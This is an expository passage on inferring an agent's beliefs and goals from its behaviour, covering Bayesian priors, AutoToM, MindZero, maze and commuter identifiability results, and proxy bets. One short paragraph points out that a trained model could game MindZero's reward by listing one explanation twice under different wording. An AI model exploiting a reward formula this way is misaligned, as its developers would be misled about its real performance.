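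On the other hand, researchers can change a language model's activations and run it again, as in the experiment that replaced Texas with California. Someone watching another agent usually can't replace its beliefs directly, and can only change what it sees or is told and then watch what it does.

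## Weighing explanations by how plausible they were beforehand

An observer who can't change an agent's beliefs can still ask which of the explanations that fit were more plausible beforehand. Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's likelihood by its prior, but a reconstruction check measures only the likelihood.

In a simple case the two match exactly. Suppose an agent's action is the output of its policy plus random noise that follows a bell curve with variance σ². Then

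−log P(a | b, g) = ‖π(b, g) − a‖² / 2σ² + constant,

so the explanation with the smallest reconstruction error is also the one that makes the action most probable. The prior appears nowhere in the formula.

The missing prior can matter even when one explanation reconstructs the behaviour slightly better than another. When the delivery robot's planner changed its speed from 4 to 4.2, a false goal of 5.25 regenerated the speed exactly and the true goal of 5 did not. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the speed is only 1.08 times as probable under the false goal as under the true one. An observer who had good reason beforehand to think a goal of 5 twice as plausible as 5.25 would still choose 5.

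### When the behaviour cannot decide

For any two explanations E₁ and E₂ of behaviour a, Bayes' rule gives

P(E₁ | a) / P(E₂ | a) = [P(a | E₁) / P(a | E₂)] × [P(E₁) / P(E₂)].

If both explanations make the behaviour equally probable, the first ratio on the right is 1, so observing the behaviour doesn't change their relative probabilities.

Suppose the observer assigns the two café explanations prior probabilities of 0.8 for "prefers A" and 0.2 for "prefers B, but doubts that it is open". Under either explanation, the probability of a trip to café A is 0.71. After one such trip, multiplying each prior by 0.71 gives 0.568 and 0.142, and dividing these by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2 again. A trip to B changes nothing either, since its probability is 0.29 under both explanations. After 1,000 mornings with 710 trips to A, both likelihoods are 0.71⁷¹⁰ × 0.29²⁹⁰, so the observer's probabilities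 are still 0.8 and 0.2.

The same record can be strong evidence against other explanations. If the agent tossed a coin each morning, a record of 100 mornings with 71 trips to A would be about 9,000 times less probable than under either café explanation. The observer can therefore become very sure that the agent isn't choosing at random, while learning nothing about which café it prefers.

MetaMind has no explicit prior, but its training introduces an implicit one. In the earlier example, a robot's action is the square of its belief, so −1 and +1 both lead to an action of 1. If the robot's own records contain four beliefs of +1 for every −1, the inverse loss alone would train the belief network to output their average, 0.6, for that action. The frequencies in the robot's records act as a prior. Using the network to interpret another robot assumes that the other robot's beliefs are distributed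 in the same way.

### How people interpret a walk to lunch

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in roughly this Bayesian way. They made 78 food-truck scenes, varying which trucks had come, the layout of the building, where the student started and the path he took. They dropped five in which no approximately rational student would have taken the path shown, leaving 73. After each animation, participants rated how much the student liked each truck and how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

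The model infers beliefs, desires and percepts (what the student sees) together, so evidence about one can change the estimate of another. If the student walks round the building and doesn't come back, an observer who can't see the far side can infer that a truck is parked there and that the student prefers it to the Korean truck.

A second experiment relied on inferences of this kind. The researchers showed 176 people an agent's path among three spots where Afghan, Burmese and Colombian food carts might stand, but not the carts themselves. Participants knew that the agent liked Afghan food best and Colombian least, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. In one scene the agent saw the north spot, walked on until it could see the west spot, then returned to the north to eat. Participants overwhelmingly placed the Burmese cart in the north, the Afghan cart in the west and the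 Colombian cart in the east, which makes sense if the Afghan cart was closed.

Baker and colleagues compared their model with three simpler ones. The first assumes that the agent always knows where everything is, and the second assumes that the agent doesn't mind how far it walks. The third leaves out mental states and predicts the ratings from cues such as whether the agent is moving towards a truck, using weights fitted to the participants' answers. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings.

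| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The movement cues did about as well as the full model on beliefs, although most of their predictions fell into two clusters. They did worst of all on desires. Averaging the scenes within each of the seven types raises the full model's correlations to 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs. For desires, nearly all the agreement is about differences between types. Ratings barely varied within a type, and the model did not predict the small differences that remained.

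Because the model's prior is nearly even, its success doesn't depend on a clever choice of weights. But the choice of which desires and beliefs to consider imposes a strong prior. The model assumes that the student wants lunch, dislikes walking and keeps the same tastes throughout, so it gives zero prior probability to a student who goes round the building to stretch his legs or to avoid someone.

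The correlations are good evidence that people assume, as the model does, that others notice what is in their line of sight, update their beliefs sensibly and don't waste steps. But they don't show that people's inferences are correct, although Baker and colleagues think the inferences may well be correct when someone is walking to food, because humans probably plan such walks efficiently. They also suggest that people expect rationality even in settings where others don't plan well, and there a model could match human observers perfectly by making the same mistake.

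Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, still score their system by how well it agrees with people because, they write, probabilistic social reasoning lacks a "ground-truth" answer. Their system uses a language model to list the possible beliefs and goals for each scene, and then treats them all as equally likely. It matched people's ratings, including those for the food trucks, better than language models that answered directly. They have a point, since nobody can look up how probable a goal is, given a path. But a person usually does have a goal, and in a simulation the programmer knows it, so we can check whether the explanations a system rates as probable tend to be true.

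### AutoToM: a language model supplies the probabilities

Baker and colleagues wrote their model by hand for one kind of scene, but AutoToM uses a language model to build one for any short story. The language model first extracts what an observer could see, such as the agent's actions, and proposes the smallest model of the agent that might answer the question, covering only the last step of the story. It then suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable, discards the unlikely ones and estimates the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs. These include the priors, which therefore reflect the language model's estimates of what people usually want and believe.

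Zhang and colleagues give each candidate model of the agent a score,

U = −H − α × (number of hidden variables),

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of its uncertainty, and α sets the cost of complexity. If the score is too low, AutoToM tries adding a variable, such as a goal or a belief, and keeps the one that raises the score most. If that isn't enough, it includes an earlier step of the story.

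In one AutoToM example, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The task is to infer whether she believes they are fresh. The first model contains the state of the roses, what she observed and what she believes, and it gives a probability of 0.50 that she does. Its score is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693, so AutoToM adds her action and her goal to the model. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet wouldn't use roses she thought were damaged, so these additions favour the right answer, that she believes they are fresh.

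The threshold is low enough that a first answer with a probability of about 0.64 would have passed. More importantly, the score rewards certainty even when the answer is wrong. Suppose AutoToM began the café problem with a model that left out beliefs and so treated the agent as knowing that both cafés were open. It would confidently conclude from the trips to A that the agent prefers A. Adding beliefs would bring back the other explanation and lower the score, so the score would favour leaving them out.

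AutoToM performs well on benchmarks. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o as the language model on five sets of questions about characters' mental states. It averaged 80.9%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone and 82.7% for AutoToM with models specified by people. The largest gain over GPT-4o, from 44.0% to 75.5%, was on MMToM-QA, where the questions are about what a person searching a home wants and where they think it is. In the published version, Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM also outperformed large reasoning models and gave confidence estimates similar to people's.

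The language model in AutoToM sometimes generates irrelevant explanations, assigns the wrong probabilities to similar ones or leaves out a relevant variable. Any explanation it doesn't generate has, in effect, a prior of zero.

### MindZero: learning to weigh several explanations

AutoToM calls its language model many times for each question, which is too slow for a household robot that has to keep up with a person. An overlapping team, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small language models to produce the explanations and their probabilities in one go. If the model lists explanations m₁, m₂ and so on with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, its reward is

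R = Σ qᵢ [log P(actions | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ.

The first term in the brackets is the likelihood, which a planning program or a larger language model estimates. The second is the prior. The last sum is the entropy of the listed probabilities, which discourages the model from settling on one explanation too early. None of these terms requires labels for the true mental states.

For a fixed list of explanations, the reward is highest when each qᵢ is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, as Bayes' rule requires. The table shows this for the café pair with priors of 0.8 and 0.2. It omits the log-likelihood because it is the same for both explanations.

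| Probabilities given to "prefers A" and "prefers B" | Reward | Reward without the entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.22 | −0.92 |

Without the entropy term, the model scores best by giving one explanation all the probability, but with it the best split is 0.8 and 0.2. Those two numbers come entirely from the prior that the researchers or their language model supplied. MindZero learns without labels, but when explanations predict the same behaviour, it can't learn from behaviour alone how to weigh them.

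A model could also exploit the formula by listing "prefers A" twice in different words, with probability 0.5 each. It would score 0.47, more than the honest answer. The prompt for the household tests includes a request for diverse goals, which may discourage this.

Zhang and colleagues tested MindZero in two simulated settings. In the first, a person on a 10 × 10 grid wants to bring two of eight coloured objects together. All goals have the same prior probability, and a planning program estimates the likelihoods. In the second, a person does household tasks such as setting a table, and a large language model estimates both the priors and the likelihoods. Each setting has two-choice questions (taken from MMToM-QA for the household setting) and an assistance task, in which a helper has to infer the goal while the person is still working. A speedup of 20% means a job of 60 steps takes 50. The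 last row of the table comes from a study in which 12 students controlled the main character in four household tasks.

| Test | Small model before training | After MindZero training | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid questions, correct | 37.7% | 95.0% | 68.0% |
| Household questions, correct | 42.8% | 72.7% | 67.2% |
| Grid assistance, speedup | 1.4% | 23.0% | 0.0% |
| Household assistance, speedup | 2.3% | 19.1% | 17.7% |
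| Household assistance with students, speedup | 2.6% | 19.7% | 23.4% |

The small models have about four billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash is one of the large commercial models Zhang and colleagues used for comparison. AutoToM scored higher than MindZero on the household questions when it used Gemini 3 Flash (80.2%), but only 54.7% with the same small model. It scored 45–57% on the grid questions, where it had to work from a text description instead of a picture.

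Here the simulator or the experimenter sets the goal, so the scores measure whether explanations are right or useful, not whether people would agree with them. The comparison on grid assistance is uneven because MindZero's prompt stated that the person always picks up the nearer object first, which was true of the simulated person, and the untrained models' prompts did not. The student study is small, with a standard error of 6.3 points on MindZero's speedup, and the difference between MindZero and Gemini 3 Flash was not statistically significant.

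Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method, one at a time, and measured the speedup in household assistance.

| Version | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Full MindZero | 19.1% |
| No explicit prior | 17.0% |
| Only one explanation at a time | 10.3% |
| No entropy term | 5.2% |

The prior was meant to stop the model from scoring well with goals that fit almost any behaviour. If the model guesses that the person wants to move every object in the home, the likelihood is high whichever object they pick up. The prior gives such a goal a low probability, as it does putting an apple in the dishwasher. Removing the prior lowered performance by only 2.1 points, which is weak evidence of any effect, since there were only 16 test episodes, each run three times. The small effect doesn't show that priors are unimportant either, because the prompt already limited the goals to five kinds of task, and a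 language model learns a lot about what people do in kitchens before this training starts.

### Does the prior do all the work?

An observer who starts with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0.8 and 0.2 will conclude that the café agent probably prefers B. The two observers could watch the agent together for years without getting any closer to agreement. One could fairly object that each has only repeated an assumption rather than inferred the preference from the behaviour.

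Taking the prior from elsewhere doesn't remove the problem. A language model's priors come largely from what people have written about people, so it may mistake someone with unusual tastes for someone with ordinary tastes and false beliefs. An even prior depends on how we list the options. If the food trucks are listed as Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, Mexican food gets a third of the probability, but if we split Mexican food into tacos and burritos, it gets half. A preference for simple explanations can be worse, because it favours the extreme splits between planner and reward that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

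But without a stated prior, a reconstruction check that has to return one explanation will still choose among several that fit equally well, and its random starting weights or the habits in its training records may decide which. A stated prior can at least be criticised, and sometimes tested. If we tell the agent that both cafés are open, the first observer should expect it to go to A with probability 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.64, and the second with probability 0.36. If the priors are meant to describe a population of such agents, we can tell 100 of them that both cafés are open and count how many go to A.

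Stating the prior also lets whoever acts on the inference see how uncertain it is. Suppose an assistant could book a table at A, which would be worth 1 if the agent prefers A and −5 if it prefers B. An assistant that kept only the most probable explanation would book. One that also considered the 0.2 probability that the agent prefers B would calculate an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 and wait or ask. MindZero's helper similarly weighs its actions across several explanations, and the drop from 19.1% to 10.3% when it had only one suggests that this helps. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues list the design of the prior as one of the things that keep those explanations diverse.

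A precise probability can still be a guess, so it helps to repeat the calculation with other priors. After 100 mornings with 71 trips to A, almost any prior leads us to conclude that the agent isn't tossing a coin. But the conclusion about which café it prefers changes if we swap the 0.8 and the 0.2.

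## Observations that separate the remaining explanations

To find out which café the agent prefers without relying on a prior, an observer needs either evidence that would differ between the two explanations or an assumption that rules one of them out. The observer could get such evidence by telling the agent that both cafés are open and seeing which one it chooses, but an observer can't always tell an agent something or be sure that it believes what it's told.

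### Moving the walls of a maze

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers an experimenter who can choose the environments in which an agent acts. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x and stays there. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows. Both explanations fit everything the agent does in this maze.

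Moving the walls separates the remaining explanations. In a second maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In a third, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four. If its discount factor is 0.8 and it stays where it arrives, the extra seven steps multiply the value of x by 0.8⁷. Staying at y must therefore be worth at least 21% as much as staying at x.

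Some ambiguity remains whatever the experimenter does. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what the agent does in any environment. Amin and Singh compare the first change to counting in cents instead of dollars. The experimenter also can't rule out that the agent is completely indifferent.

If the experimenter can give actions any consequences, very few environments are enough to find everything else. To find the best state, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between staying in one and moving to its partner. This eliminates half the candidates, and the experimenter repeats it with the rest until one is left. The same method finds the worst state. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads either to the best state or to the worst. The gamble starts at even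 odds. If the agent takes it, the experimenter lowers the chance of the best state to 25% in the next environment, and if the agent refuses, the experimenter raises it to 75%.

One environment can test all the states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. With 100 states, about 20 environments would determine every reward to within 1% of the difference between the highest and lowest rewards.

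A real experimenter cannot make a step to the left carry a mouse across the room, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only put up walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's inferred reward was more than 5, even with the best maze and settings they tried, which is no better than guessing 5 everywhere. The largest error was 0.97 after 25 randomly drawn mazes, and 0.27 after 25 mazes selected by a program to exclude as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. Sixteen of the program's mazes were enough to match the result from 25 random ones.

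The simulated agents behaved optimally as soon as the walls moved. A real mouse would first have to explore, and an observer might wrongly infer from its exploration that it liked the squares it visited.

### A patient commuter becomes impatient

Cao and colleagues showed that a softmax agent's policy determines its reward function except for one number per state. They also proved that a second policy can determine those numbers if it comes from an agent with the same reward function but a different discount factor or a sufficiently different environment.

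The commuter's walk shows how. Suppose that from the park she can only go on to the station. Let x be her reward for walking straight from the office to the station, y her reward for reaching the park, and z her reward for the walk from the park to the station. The park route is then worth

y + γz − x

more to her than the direct one. If β = 1 and she takes the park route 90% of the time, this difference is 2.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true rewards (x = 6, y = 1, z = 8) fit, but so does a short-sighted explanation in which z is 0 and reaching the park is worth 2.2 more than walking straight to the station.

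Now her discount factor drops to 0.5, and she takes the park route only 27% of the time. The difference in value is −1, so the second equation is y − x + 0.5z = −1. Subtracting it from the first gives 0.4z = 3.2, so z is 8 and y − x is −5, which match the true rewards.

The second discount factor has to be different enough from the first. In the table, the observer's estimate of how often she takes the park route after the change is half a percentage point too high.

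| Second discount factor | True share of park walks | z inferred from the true share | z inferred from the recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 8 | 7.9 |
| 0.8 | 80.2% | 8 | 7.7 |
| 0.89 | 89.3% | 8 | 2.7 |

With a second discount factor of 0.89, the observer divides a difference in value by 0.01, which multiplies any error by 100. Even after about 3,800 walks, an error of half a point would be typical. The two records identify z in theory, but in practice the observer would learn almost nothing about it. Cao and colleagues make the same point about their theorem, since real policies and transition probabilities always come with some statistical error.

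Even with perfect records, we learn only the difference between x and y. No move leads back to the office, so adding the same amount to the rewards for both moves out of it never affects a choice. When the two environments differ enough to meet the theorem's condition, this ambiguity also disappears, and the reward functions that fit differ only by a constant added to every reward.

Cao and colleagues tested the result on a simulated agent with 10 states and five actions. Starting from six random guesses, they searched for a reward function that would reproduce the agent's policy at a discount factor of 0.95. Each search reproduced the policy almost exactly but got the rewards wrong. When the reward function also had to reproduce a second policy, at a discount factor of 0.25, the searches consistently found the true rewards up to a constant, with some numerical error.

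The reward function has to stay the same while the discount factor changes. If the commuter has become impatient because a child is waiting for her at home, reaching the station may also be worth more to her than before. The calculation above also requires the observer to know both discount factors. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that relaxes this requirement by showing that experts who plan different distances ahead can reveal their discount factors as well as their rewards.

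### Likes and dislikes that never affect a choice

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned Cao and colleagues' condition into one that a computer can easily check. Two environments with n states have 2n unknown numbers, one for each state in each environment. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the two environments place 2n − 1 independent constraints on these numbers. In all 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states, there were 35 independent constraints, so the reward function was identifiable up to a constant.

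An observer who has only estimates of the transition probabilities needs a safety margin, because a small error can make an inadequate pair of environments pass. Rolland and colleagues give a version of the test that measures how far the pair is from failing. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this distance must be more than about 2.5 times the error in the estimates.

They also prove that some rewards stay hidden however many agents we watch. Suppose the commuter enjoys sunny days whichever way she walks. She can't influence the weather, so this enjoyment never affects her route, and watching her in a rainier city wouldn't reveal it. We could still learn that she prefers the park when it is sunny, because that preference does affect her route. In general, a reward stays hidden if it depends only on a part of the agent's situation that changes independently of the agent's actions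 and the rest of its surroundings.

For many predictions, this doesn't matter. Rolland and colleagues simulated agents on a grid where the wind also pushed them one square at each step. They couldn't identify the rewards, but after watching four agents under different patterns of wind, they could predict the best policy under any other pattern. Their general rule is that we can predict an agent's policy in a new environment exactly when watching an agent there would tell us nothing more about the reward function. We can predict the commuter's route in any weather, but not whether she would move to a sunnier city if she could.

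In a model of a company's investments, an assumption made up for missing observations. The company can't control changes in its productivity, and two environments gave only 552 of the 799 constraints needed to identify the reward. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), the same two environments were enough to identify it exactly.

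### Assuming that beliefs are accurate

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent thinks the world works. If we have to infer that too, there are far more unknowns. With three states and two actions, a softmax policy provides three independent numbers. There are 19 unknowns: six for the reward function, 12 for the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions, and one for the discount factor.

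Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent's probabilities match the real ones. The analyst can then estimate the 12 numbers from what happens after each action. Analysts often assume a value for the discount factor too. If they also assume they know the reward of one action in each state, only three rewards remain unknown, matching the three numbers the policy provides.

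In the café example, suppose café B is open on 90% of mornings. If the agent has rational expectations, it gives B a 0.9 chance of being open. B's value times that chance is 3.6, so a meal there is worth 4 to the agent, less than the 5 it gets from a meal at A. Assuming rational expectations would therefore rule out the explanation that the agent prefers B but doubts it is open.

An agent with rational expectations can still be wrong on a particular day. The student who expected the Mexican truck could have had rational expectations, as long as the truck comes about as often as he thinks. But someone who has never heard that café B extended its opening hours doesn't have rational expectations about those hours. If we assumed they did, we would mistake their false belief for a dislike of the food at B, and that explanation would still fit all their choices.

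### Assuming that the reward is known

Assuming that we know the reward is sometimes more plausible. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues inferred what professional tennis players believe about their own serves. The state is the score within a game, the action is the direction of the serve, and the reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. We can then infer from the players' choices how they think serve direction affects their chances.

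Suppose a player serves wide on 70% of deciding points and down the middle on the rest. Under the softmax rule with β = 10, she must believe that serving wide raises her chance of winning by ln(0.7/0.3)/10 ≈ 0.085, or 8.5 percentage points. If the real advantage in match records is three percentage points, she overestimates it. An analyst who assumed rational expectations couldn't find this mistake and would have to conclude that she enjoys serving wide.

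Her choices reveal only the difference between the two probabilities. She might think she wins 70% of the points when she serves wide and 61.5% when she doesn't, or 60% and 51.5%. Anderson and colleagues therefore also restrict the form a player's beliefs can take. Their assumption about the reward is reasonable for professionals, although a player might also choose a serve to save energy or keep her opponent guessing in later games.

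### A bet on something else

A person's real stake in an outcome may be much harder to determine than a tennis player's. Tsakas gives the example of a woman who thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. A dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, because they can enjoy it together, so she would pay at most $10,000 for a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. An observer who assumed that money is worth the same to her either way would wrongly conclude that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery.

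Tsakas proposes asking her about something related, which he calls a proxy. Suppose her husband enters a trial of a promising drug, and she knows he has an equal chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which he got. We can therefore offer her bets that pay only if he recovers. One is on his having had the placebo, and the others are on random draws with known odds. A dollar is worth the same to her in all these bets, so her choices show how likely she thinks it is that he had the placebo if he recovers. A second set of bets, which pay only if he stays paralysed, shows how likely she thinks it is that he had the placebo in that case.

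In Tsakas's example, these two probabilities are 0.125 and 0.75. Let p be her overall probability that her husband will recover, before she knows whether he got the drug. Her probability for the placebo has to average out at 0.5, so

0.125p + 0.75(1 − p) = 0.5,

which gives p = 0.4. Multiplying gives the probability of each combination:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.35 | 0.15 |
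| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If he gets the placebo, his chance of recovery is 0.05/0.5 = 10%. A placebo shouldn't change his chances, at least if he doesn't know he is in a trial, so she also believed his chance was 10% before anyone mentioned the drug. The table shows that she thinks the drug would raise his chances to 70%.

The proxy has to be strongly related to the outcome, for the same reason that the two discount factors have to be far apart. If she thought the drug would raise his chance of recovery only from 10% to 12%, her two probabilities for the placebo would be about 0.455 and 0.506. If these were measured with bets only to the nearest whole percent, the same calculation would put his chance of recovery without the drug at 15% instead of 10%. In Tsakas's example, rounding 0.125 up to 0.13 changes the answer only from 10% to 10.5%.

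When there is no trial, the proxy could be a favourable prognosis that is equally likely to come from an expert or a charlatan. This would be easier to arrange for Mr Smith, the surgeon whose wife wants to know her chances. He surely cares whether she lives, but if he already knew the outcome, he might not care who had predicted it.

An investigator can't confirm from a person's choices that the person has no stake in the proxy. If the husband stayed paralysed, his wife might be especially upset to learn that he had been given the placebo, and a dollar might then be worth less to her. Tsakas accepts that his assumption is untestable, like the usual assumption of state-independent utility, but his method lets the investigator look for a proxy for which the assumption is plausible.

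### Pedestrians whose beliefs are on record

Another approach is to learn from agents whose mental states we already know. Doering and colleagues did this by simulating pedestrians. Their world has 24 destinations, four for each of six kinds of activity. A pedestrian chooses an activity according to fixed preferences, then chooses among the places for that activity that they believe are open, and takes a nearly shortest path there. All the places are open, so any belief that one is closed is false.

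Without the simulator's records, pedestrians with different beliefs and preferences could be impossible to tell apart. Suppose one of the six activities is eating out, and a pedestrian's preferences among the four cafés are 50%, 30%, 20% and 0%. If she believes that her favourite is closed, she goes to the second café on 60% of her trips for food and to the third on 40%. A pedestrian who believes that everything is open but has preferences of 0%, 60%, 40% and 0% does the same.

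The network receives 10 of the pedestrian's past routes, five recent ones to compare with them, and the part of the current route walked so far, so that it can detect changes of habit. But a change of habit is evidence of a false belief only if tastes stay fixed. In real life, a pedestrian who stopped going to her favourite café might have grown tired of the food.

When the routes show no such change, the network can learn from labels only how common each explanation is. If 30 of every 100 labelled pedestrians with the same pattern of visits believed that the first café was closed, the network should give that belief a probability of 0.3, which is a prior that the researchers measured instead of assuming.

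Doering and colleagues also changed the inferred states directly. When they replaced a pedestrian's preferences with a preference for a different activity, the predicted destinations shifted towards places for that activity. They also marked places as closed, and describe the effect as complex. In the simulator, however, the effect is simple. When a pedestrian believes a place is closed, all of its probability moves to the other places of the same kind.

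These experiments test whether the network uses beliefs and preferences in roughly the right way to predict destinations. The researchers changed the network's description of the pedestrian, not the pedestrian, so the experiments don't show whether the network had inferred the right beliefs and preferences. Records of real people's movements don't include labels for beliefs and desires, so the researchers say work on real people will have to rely on indirect checks.

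### When no new evidence is available

An observer who can't run experiments or obtain labels may still be able to rule out some answers. In the café example, the value of a meal at B times the agent's believed chance that B is open is 3.6, and a meal at A is worth 5. The agent prefers B only if a meal there is worth more than 5, which requires the believed chance to be below 3.6/5 = 0.72. If we know that the agent has seen B open on most mornings and would put the chance at 0.8 or more, we can conclude that it prefers A, even without knowing the exact probability.

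Bellot, Richens and Everitt work out limits on what an AI system might do in a new situation. In their medical example, treatment 1 had succeeded in 60% of cases and treatment 0 in 40%. Once a new drug fixed the patients' blood pressure, the system could believe that treatment 1's advantage was anything from −40 to +80 percentage points.

An invented example shows where such a range comes from. Suppose we have records of 100 patients on each treatment, and 40 in each group already had the blood pressure that the drug imposes. All 40 who had treatment 1 recovered, as did 20 of the 40 who had treatment 0. The drug doesn't change these patients' blood pressure, so they should do as well as before. The records don't show how the other 60 in each group would do at the new blood pressure, so the system could believe that all of them would recover or that none would. Treatment 1 could therefore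 succeed in 40–100% of cases and treatment 0 in 20–80%.

The range is much narrower if 90 patients in each group already had that blood pressure. Suppose 55 of the 90 recovered with treatment 1 and 35 of the 90 with treatment 0. Suppose also that five of the other 10 in each group recovered, so the overall rates are still 60% and 40%.

| Patients per 100 already at that blood pressure | Treatment 1 succeeds | Treatment 0 succeeds | Advantage of treatment 1, in points |
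|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40–100% | 20–80% | −40 to +80 |
| 90 | 55–65% | 35–45% | +10 to +30 |

In the second row, the observer can rule out a switch to treatment 0. With more than two treatments, the same reasoning might rule out some and leave the choice among the others open.

This conclusion assumes that the observer knows the system's goal and that the system is right about the cases it has already seen. If it preferred the cheaper treatment, or had misread its own records, it could still switch. But the observer doesn't need to know which causal model the system uses. Many models fit the records in the second row, and they give different predictions of how well each treatment would work with the drug, but treatment 1 is better under all of them.
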